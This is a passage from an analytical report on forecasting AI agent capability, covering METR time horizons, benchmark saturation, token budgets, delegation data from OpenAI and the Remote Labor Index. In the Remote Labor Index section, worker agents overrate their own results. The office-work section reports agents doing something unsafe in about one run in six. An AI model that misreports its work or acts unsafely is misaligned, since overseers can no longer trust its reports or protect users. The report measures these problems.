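| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (using old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is no faster than the trend since 2024 on either set of tasks. Part of the shift came from the change in tasks. The set of 228 tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which steepened the trend line. METR thinks the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

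Some of the acceleration is probably real, however. Epoch AI, a research group, found a speed-up on three measures of AI capability, but not on the machine learning test WeirdML V2, for which it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, describes the same change as a rise from about threefold growth a year before 2024 to about tenfold, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

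If so, horizons may have grown faster because training improved execution on checkable tasks. A decomposition score wouldn't necessarily have given early warning of this. A forecaster can check whether the score also rose faster from 2024, and whether it did so before the horizons did.

### Other agent benchmarks

Benchmarks that report the percentage of tasks solved are easier to run than time-horizon evaluations because nobody has to time people doing the tasks. Their weakness is that scores can't go above 100%, and the table shows how close some have come.

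| Benchmark | What the agent does | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in open-source software | About 64% (April 2025) | 75% (August 2025) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operates a computer through its screen | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Works out how to win unfamiliar games | | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| ExploitBench | Attacks vulnerable software | | 100% (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |

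The SWE-bench Verified scores were the best at the time, according to Aaron Staley's comment in tdo's thread. They are far too old to describe current models. The other scores come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra saturated both ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, so neither can measure further progress. OSWorld 2.0 still had room for improvement, and its score doesn't reflect gains in speed, with GPT-6 Astra taking about 40 minutes per task compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

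Changes between versions of a test make it hard to build a long series of scores. The OSWorld scores come from the second version of that test, so they can't extend a series that began with the first. OpenAI's announcement uses version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, while AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) uses version 2.0. A drop in scores from one version to the next would normally mean that the tasks got harder. As with METR's tasks, the remedy is to run some of the same models on both versions.

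Percentages also don't show how much ability a gain represents. Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons for SWE-bench Verified using its own estimates of how long each bug takes to fix. These horizons doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024, twice as fast as on METR's tasks in the same period. The estimates assume someone who already knows the software, so they may be too short for the easier bugs compared with METR's timings. That would lower the horizons of weaker models and make growth look faster.

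### Whether longer tasks are harder

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption in October on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. This let them use all the models' results to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, then compare that difficulty with the time people needed.

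Task difficulty for models increased fairly steadily with the time humans needed, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly increased. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve that all the models share. On all 12 of their measures, the curve predicted results more accurately than the straight line for groups of related tasks left out of the fit. It made the most difference for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moved some of those horizons outside METR's 95% intervals.

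This matters for a leading indicator because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are in that range. If models' general ability had improved at a constant rate from 2023 to 2025, horizons would have risen quickly as models passed through the flat region and more slowly afterwards. A decomposition score that rose steadily over the same years would appear first to lag behind agents and then to lead them, only because of which tasks METR had.

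Nguyen and Fithian also used item response theory to give each model an ability score, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. The rescaled scores almost exactly matched the horizons from the straight-line method, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its minutes are misleading. The ability score is the better outcome for testing whether planning scores predict agent performance, but hours are still useful for explaining the result to people who don't work with these statistics.

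When a model was run several times on the same task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, this figure would be about 60%. Running a model six times on one task therefore adds much less information than running it once on each of six tasks, so a limited testing budget is better spent on more tasks.

### How far off the levels could be

The human times are uncertain too. METR treats the average for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts and leaves out people who gave up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the LessWrong forum in November, carried this uncertainty through to the final estimates.

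The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded. If METR's testers were all faster or all slower than typical experts by about as much as testers usually differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, and a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

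A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents could pass any fixed task length, such as a 40-hour week, more than four months earlier or later than the chart suggests. With a doubling time of seven months, the difference could be more than eight months. Forecasters can largely avoid this problem by comparing models with each other, since the error would affect them all in the same way.

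The reanalysis couldn't test for one bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are. The horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the real doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Which people are timed matters at least as much as the number of attempts. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon might therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the project well.

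Small choices in the analysis mattered more as fewer tasks remained that models failed. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. The January estimates in the table above predate it. The shape of the trend would be open to dispute even with perfect data on past models, since *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows that four plausible curves fit the data equally well but diverge in the future.

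### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but the horizons themselves are much longer or shorter. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model with a horizon of a day in programming might have a horizon of a few minutes in another field.

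The measure may not work in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to calculate horizons for understanding videos, where the time humans needed for a task was a poor guide to whether a model could do it. A later study by other researchers found a similarly weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where models fail at short tasks about as often as at long ones, a small improvement in ability can produce a large rise in the horizon.

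METR's method seems better suited to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to these puzzles and compared it with a model in which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if errors occurred at a constant rate. The two approaches ranked the AI models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, so a good fit to METR's curve is not evidence of why agents fail on longer problems. According to the paper, its horizons also depend on which puzzles were chosen and which people provided the times.

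Even within software, how well agents perform depends on the kind of task. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The new tests in November included more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that models were weaker where the work required judgment.

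A decomposition score should therefore come from the same kind of work as the outcome it is meant to predict. Scores on plans for cleaning a fridge might not predict time horizons on software tasks, even if planning drives both, because models learn the two fields at different rates. If the concern is agents that carry out cyberattacks, the planning test and the outcome series should both contain cybersecurity goals.

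### How results depend on the token budget

An agent's horizon also depends on how much computing the tester allows. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models' 80% horizon rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. Letting the same agents work for longer therefore increased their horizon sevenfold, which is equivalent to about ten months of progress at METR's latest doubling time.

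Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI studied 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own, and found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One of AISI's exercises, a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones", would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

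A low token budget can also make progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the smaller budget, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

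Each additional token helps less as the budget grows. In its earlier cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 2 million tokens to 4 million helps about as much as going from 20 million to 40 million. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, more tokens soon stopped helping. AISI thinks more tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for example by running its code. If so, a larger budget mainly helps agents carry out their plans and recover from mistakes, and a chatbot's planning scores would be of little use for predicting how much an agent gains from it.

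Kwa and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by setting token limits high enough for success rates to level off. That becomes expensive or impossible if success rates keep rising. In a July review of alternative measures, METR (2026) recommends one that accounts for spending in such cases. One option is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. For example, if an agent speeds up a program more than a human engineer does when each has $500 to spend, ties with the engineer at $2,000, and does worse beyond that, its expenditure horizon is $2,000.

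This measure suits open-ended work, but it has no finite value once agents do better than people at every budget. METR notes that the ratio of human cost to agent cost for the same result would still be informative then. For a series that has to run for years, the simplest precaution is to test every model at the same two or three budgets and publish all the results. The higher budgets show what a well-funded user could already do, and the lowest delays saturation by keeping some tasks out of reach.

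## Judging when agents are practical in real work

METR's time horizons describe tasks that METR chose and knows how to score, but someone with a job to delegate needs to know whether using an agent is better than doing the work by hand. That depends on how often the agent succeeds without help, what each run costs, how long the result takes to check, and how much of their real work people are willing to hand over. Different cut-offs for these can shift the date when agents count as practical by more than a year.

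### When delegating a task saves money

Suppose a task takes a person *H* hours. An agent tries it first, at a cost equal to *c* hours of the person's pay, and succeeds with probability *s*. The person then spends *v* hours checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent failed. On average, delegating costs *c* + *v* + (1 − *s*)*H* hours of pay, which is less than *H* when

*s* > (*c* + *v*) / *H*.

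Suppose a task would take three hours for a person who costs $100 an hour. If an agent's run costs $30 and the person needs half an hour to check the result, the agent has to succeed 27% of the time to break even. If the check takes two hours because the person has to read unfamiliar code line by line, the agent has to succeed 77% of the time. The price of the run matters less in this example, since doubling it raises the 27% to 37%.

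The formula assumes that the check catches every failure. An agent whose mistakes reach customers or delete files needs a much higher success rate.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The most detailed public record of agents doing real work begins with OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI classifier estimated how long each task in researchers' coding-agent sessions would take a person and labeled whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

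A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reported how often agents succeeded without intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks agents finished rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

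The kind of task mattered as much as its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for model inference and serving (the software that runs finished models for users). The remaining 75% of inference and serving tasks can include some that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in, so Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, is too harsh in calling this a 75% failure rate.

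Researchers also use agents heavily. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400, up 62% from September, and use at the 90th percentile would have cost $23,000. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found the growth rate in the title. Asked a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. These researchers evidently find agents practical, although most of the longer tasks still fail or need help.

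The table compares several possible definitions of "practical". The rows with success rates and costs assume that the odds of success keep growing at the rate they did between March and October.

| Definition of practical | Date |
|---|---|
| Delegating a three-hour task saves money (half-hour check) | April 2026 |
| Agents at OpenAI run for more hours than its researchers work | Summer 2026 |
| OpenAI's own goal of an automated "research intern" | September 2026 |
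| Half of two-to-four-hour tasks succeed without help | November 2026 |
| Half of four-to-eight-hour tasks succeed without help | January 2027 |
| Delegating a three-hour task saves money (two-hour check) | July 2027 |
| 80% of two-to-four-hour tasks succeed without help | August 2027 |
| 80% of four-to-eight-hour tasks succeed without help | September 2027 |

The later dates are only illustrations. If the same trend continued to 95%, the longer tasks would reach it before the shorter ones, so two measurements can't support a forecast that far ahead. But the agents are the same in every row, and changing only the checking time moves the date by 15 months. OpenAI met its own goal early in the list partly because it defined an intern as a system that works "under human direction", which allows interventions.

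### How the success rate could rise without better agents

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from improved ability. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of task, and agents' success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47%.

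This may have happened to some extent. In OpenAI's September data, technical help and monitoring grew notably between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour task can be routine or very difficult.

The number of interventions can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. A researcher watching one agent may correct it at the first odd step, while a researcher running six may not look until the agents have finished. Some runs that would have counted as "succeeded with help" would then count as "succeeded without help".

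OpenAI could correct for changes in the mix of tasks by calculating the success rate for each kind of task and averaging the rates with the same weights every month. A better test would be to run old and new models, without human intervention, on a saved random sample of real requests and the files the agent had at the time. The November comparison also used a new method, so its figures should not be used to extend the September charts.

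The share of real work that people delegate is harder to measure than the success rate. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, but an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual users who had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to do at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in 2026. This share is a good sign of what people think is worth trying, but it counts failed requests as well as successful ones.

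### Freelance and office work

Research at an AI company is an unusually favorable setting for agents, since much of it is programming and the users are experts. The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it includes 240 real projects from 23 fields of freelance work, which took professionals over 6,000 hours in total. Human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

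The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Some of the increase came from better scaffolds, which the Center for AI Safety introduced along with the new models. Anthropic has released newer models since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

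The cost test is less encouraging than the trend. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950. It probably spent less on many projects, and a client could save money by giving it only the kinds of work it does well. Still, the client would have to inspect about six results for each one worth keeping.

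In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on this index to go along with real usefulness. They note that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that agents could take over a whole profession.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. After some tuning, the judge matched the human results on older models, but it scored the newest ones far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3%. OpenAI's data could have the same problem, because a classifier that becomes more lenient toward newer models would exaggerate their progress. The problem is probably smaller there, since it is easier to check whether code runs than whether a client would accept a ring design. OpenAI could check for it by having people review a random sample of sessions from each month.

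Agents do better on everyday office tasks. ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026, gives agents 100 tasks with short requests and realistic clutter, such as emails, receipts and calendar files. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that even agents based on the leading models fail to complete four tasks in ten on average. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports safety failures in 15.7% of 53,100 benchmark runs. A company might accept an agent that finishes 60% of its tasks, but not one that does something unsafe in about one run in six.

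### Are real-work horizons much shorter than benchmark horizons?

In November, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results. Naam compares time horizons at 80% success. For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam converts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon.

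The converted horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. When Naam instead uses the best model available on September 1, the benchmark horizon is 26.7 hours and the ratios rise to 133 and 177. These ratios imply a real-work horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict, and that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them.

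The four success rates from OpenAI's November report allow a rough check. The table shows the result of fitting METR's curve to the two time bands, treating each band as a single length near its middle (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| OpenAI's delegated tasks, no intervention | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

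The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, and the 80% horizon did grow slowly. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, at a rate of one doubling every five months, which isn't very far from METR's 3.6 months. The slow growth at 80% may be partly due to the curve, since better results on long tasks can pull the 80% estimate down. Only success rates on real tasks of 10 to 30 minutes can show whether agents have become more reliable at short jobs.

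Naam's critics have objected to the use of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they have a point. In METR's own tests in November, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. In tdo's figures for GPT-5, the 50% horizon is about 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon in METR's tests would be about five hours, far below Naam's 26.7. That would be about 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, rather than 133 times.

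Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain part of the larger ratios, but not the ratio of 33, which compares a benchmark estimate for OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own results. The claim is also hard to test because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the assessment's main finding as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, but the rate of progress doesn't measure how often Anthropic's agents finish their tasks.

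Some real requests are also impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to analyze a file that no longer exists. METR tries to remove tasks like these, but in real work they count as failures. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could score above 80%. Removing that assumed 20% from the October figures raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44, a big correction that still closes only a small part of the gap.

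The best reply is that the tasks and the people differ. METR times people who are new to the problem, while OpenAI's classifier may be estimating the time for a researcher who already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues found a 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers, which could account for most of a 25-fold gap. Comparing hours makes even less sense for the Remote Labor Index. Success there didn't fall as projects took professionals longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate horizons.

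Even after these corrections, there is good reason to believe Naam's basic point that a 27-hour benchmark horizon doesn't justify handing over 27 hours of ordinary work. The exact ratios are unreliable because they depend on how Naam converts scores and on whose hours are counted. The evidence that benchmark growth rates are wrong is weaker still, at least for 50% success.

### Goals without quick feedback

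Most of the tests so far have answers that someone can check soon after the agent finishes. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

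Designing an evaluation is close to what people usually mean by breaking down an open-ended goal. The designer has to decide what to measure, which tasks would reveal it and how someone could cheat. A model can list steps that cover all of this and still produce a test nobody wants. The list would get full marks on a planning benchmark that checks only whether steps are valid and in order. Many human proposals are useless too, so METR could make the result easier to interpret by mixing in designs from people and hiding who wrote each one.

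*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured a smaller part of the same skill. Experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs where opinions were strong. Human researchers agree with its choices an estimated 77% of the time, while Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was about a third of the way from chance to human level. With so few pairs, the standard error is about five points.

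These weaknesses fit how developers train models, since it is hard to reward the choice of a research direction when the results take a year to arrive. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. An indicator for open-ended work should therefore include some goals where the hard part is deciding which subgoals are worth pursuing, with experts as judges.

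### Who divides the work among many agents

People increasingly use agents in groups. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. If a model had divided a large goal among these agents by itself, that would be direct evidence of goal decomposition in real work, but the person or the scaffold may have divided it instead.

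OpenAI tracks how many of its researchers have four or more agents running at the same time, and the number is rising. A researcher might start one agent on a bug, another on an experiment and a third on a data set, and each agent can start subagents to handle parts of its task. The count includes these subagents, so it doesn't distinguish a researcher who wrote four separate requests from one who wrote a single request that an agent divided among three subagents.

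Other evidence suggests that people still do most of the work of breaking high-level goals into smaller ones. OpenAI states that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that agents produce. That share is a poor measure on its own, since a plan for a week of work may fit on one page while the code runs to thousands of lines. Agents probably do much of the decomposition of smaller tasks, because a researcher running several agents has little time to write out every step.

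In the Remote Labor Index, the most important division of the work came from the scaffold. A worker agent produced the deliverable, and a separate critic agent opened the files, compared them with the client's brief and sent back a list of problems until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because workers overrated their own results, and found that it improved the work. The worker still had to divide a project such as an animated advertisement into scenes, drawings and sound, but it didn't have to decide to have its work reviewed.

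A company could record whether a person, a fixed rule in the scaffold or a model created each subtask. It could then report the longest task that a model divided by itself, alongside the number of agents running. For a sample of projects, it could also give agents only the overall goal and compare their results with those of agents given subtasks that a researcher wrote. If the results were about as good, the researcher's decomposition would no longer be adding much.

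## Testing whether planning scores predict agent performance

Researchers have had some success predicting agents' scores from chatbot benchmarks, but they used general capability as the predictor. No published study appears to have tested whether also measuring a model's skill at decomposition improves these predictions. Comparing planning scores with METR's time horizons doesn't answer that question, because language models have improved at almost everything since 2022.

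### Three tests of an indicator

Researchers can test the hypothesis by checking whether planning scores correlate with agent performance, whether they rise before it does, and whether they improve on predictions based on general capability alone.

A correlation between planning scores and agent performance is the easiest of these to show and the least informative. A model's release date would also correlate with agent performance, since newer models are better at most things, even though release date doesn't measure planning.

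A planning score could give a few weeks' notice of how the same model will perform as an agent, because testers can score a chatbot on the day it comes out, while a time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks and often longer. For example, Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and METR added its horizon in February 2026. Planning scores could give a year's notice only if planning improved in one generation of models and agent performance improved in a later one.

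Added information is the hardest to show. It requires *c*, the weight on the decomposition score *D* in the equation *A* = *a* + *bG* + *cD* + error, to be above zero when general capability *G* is already included. If *D* and *G* have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of *c* is larger than it would be for unrelated scores by a factor of

1 / √(1 − *r*²).

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.90 between its general index and the benchmarks that go into it. If a planning test correlated that strongly with the index, the standard error on planning's separate contribution would be 2.3 times as large as if the two were uncorrelated, and researchers could easily miss a small contribution.

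### From chatbot benchmarks to agent scores

The founding study in this area is *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024). They collected the scores of 77 models on eight standard benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models.

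The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance. It was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues interpreted it as general capability. The second gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming. Together, the three components explained about 97% of the variance.

To predict a new score, they combined the components and passed the result through an S-shaped curve:

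score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*·*S* + *α*)).

Here *S* is the model's list of component values, and *β* and *α* are the fitted weights and constant. When the combined value in the exponent rises from −2 to 2 in steps of 1, the score goes from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. Steady progress in general capability can therefore look like a sudden jump on a particular test. This relationship let Ruan and colleagues use weak models to predict when stronger ones would succeed at tasks where other researchers had described the ability as appearing without warning.

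They applied the same method to two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They fitted the curve without the best 10% of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The curve accurately predicted how these models would score, even though they were well ahead of the models used to fit it.

This is good evidence that a chatbot's test scores help predict the performance of the agent built on it. But it consists of three predictions about two models, and those models were stronger than the rest, not newer. The study did include a real forecast for other tasks. Its authors published their formulas in May 2024 and by September had checked them on 20 newer models, with good results. All of this happened before reasoning models appeared.

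None of the predictors was a planning test. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had the largest weight in predicting scores on both agent benchmarks. Writing a program involves dividing a goal into ordered steps, so HumanEval may partly measure decomposition. It also measures execution, which here means writing exact instructions without mistakes. To find out which of these mattered, a forecaster would have to add a separate test of each to the equation.

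### Forecasts made a year ahead

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to forecast benchmark scores. Each used either a model's release date or its training compute to predict the score, either directly or by first predicting a measure of general capability. That measure was either the first component from Ruan and colleagues' method or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer.

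They tested the methods on 38 models by fitting each method to older models and using it to predict newer ones. When they knew the new model's general factor, the typical error was 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.080 with the Arena rating, 0.102 with training compute and 0.146 with the release date. A real forecaster also has to predict a future model's rating. The next table shows the errors for the complete methods, tested on the best models of their time.

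| Starting point | Straight to the benchmark | Through the Arena rating | Through the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

Predicting scores through a measure of general capability helped in three of four cases. But the comparison used only question-and-answer benchmarks, so it didn't test how well the methods work for agents. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Arena ratings to forecast how agents would perform in January 2026.

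| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is expert level) | 0.73 | no forecast |

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *The November Revolution* (2026). That is eight points below the forecast for the best scaffold, about the error we would expect from the earlier tests. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that leaving out reasoning models made their forecasts too low, but this one was slightly too high.

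The other two forecasts are harder to grade. The RE-Bench forecast assumed that METR would continue to put little effort into elicitation, and the simple-scaffold forecast for Cybench assumed a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. AISI's sevenfold difference between token budgets is a good reason not to compare these forecasts with scores from more generous runs. The RE-Bench forecast was also very uncertain, putting expert-level performance at around December 2026 with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

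The gap between the two scaffolds matters more for an indicator than the accuracy of any one forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. According to the forecasts, agents would reach 90% around March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028 with the simple one. A chatbot's Arena rating is the same whichever scaffold is used, and its planning score would be too. Anyone who predicts agent performance from a chatbot test therefore has to state which scaffold the prediction assumes, because a wrong assumption could make the predicted date wrong by almost two years.

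Forecasters can also leave out chatbot results and extend the trend in agents' results. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by December. Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time.

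METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the forecast that Cotra abandoned than to its replacement. It comes from new and harder tasks, so it doesn't prove the first forecast right. But even with a clear trend and the best data available, a forecaster couldn't predict the result ten months ahead to within a factor of four, and part of the uncertainty was about how to measure it.

### What general capability leaves unexplained

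A planning score adds information only if agents' results depend on something besides general capability. The most widely used measure of general capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. A model's expected score on each benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its index rises. Because the index combines many tests, it can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate.

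Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the variation in scores that remains after this general dimension is removed. The first principal component of the scores behind the index explained about half of the variance, with similar positive weights on every major benchmark. The second component had positive weights on agent tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights on video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 was among the lowest.

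This component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. If it is real, some models are better agents than their general capability suggests, and a second predictor could be useful, though it is less clear that planning would be that predictor. Formal planning problems resemble hard mathematics more than office work, and reasoning models do well at both planning and mathematics. Planning scores might then be higher for models that are worse agents than their general capability suggests, which would give *c* the wrong sign. Corrêa and colleagues' results can't show whether this happens, because they include no Claude models.

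The analysis gives two possible explanations for the dominant first component. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce similar scores, but if there is one deep ability, any hard test will track it, and decomposition has no special value as an indicator. If the abilities are separate, a developer could train a model to plan better without making it a better agent, and planning scores could stop predicting agent performance without warning.

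Researchers also disagree about how many abilities the scores reveal. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) with another that found only one. Kearns (2025) gives a reason to distrust the single factor in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure). Kearns analyzed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and at first found one factor that explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. This factor was closely related to a model's parameter count, so it looked more like a measure of size than of ability.

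When Kearns treated size as a separate cause, the large factor split into smaller ones. One covered tasks that involve several steps of reasoning and tracking a changing state, such as following objects as people swap them. This factor appeared mostly in the largest models. Tracking state is part of execution in the sense used here, so the result suggests that execution may be separable from other skills, but the evidence is weak because all the tasks were multiple-choice questions. Kearns's model also predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than Ruan and colleagues' method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

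The choice of *G* could therefore decide the result. Training models to reason at length improved both formal planning and agent performance. If *G* comes mostly from older benchmarks that don't capture this change, a planning score will seem to add information even if it only identifies the reasoning models. A careful study would include whether each model is a reasoning model as a separate variable.

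### A worked example

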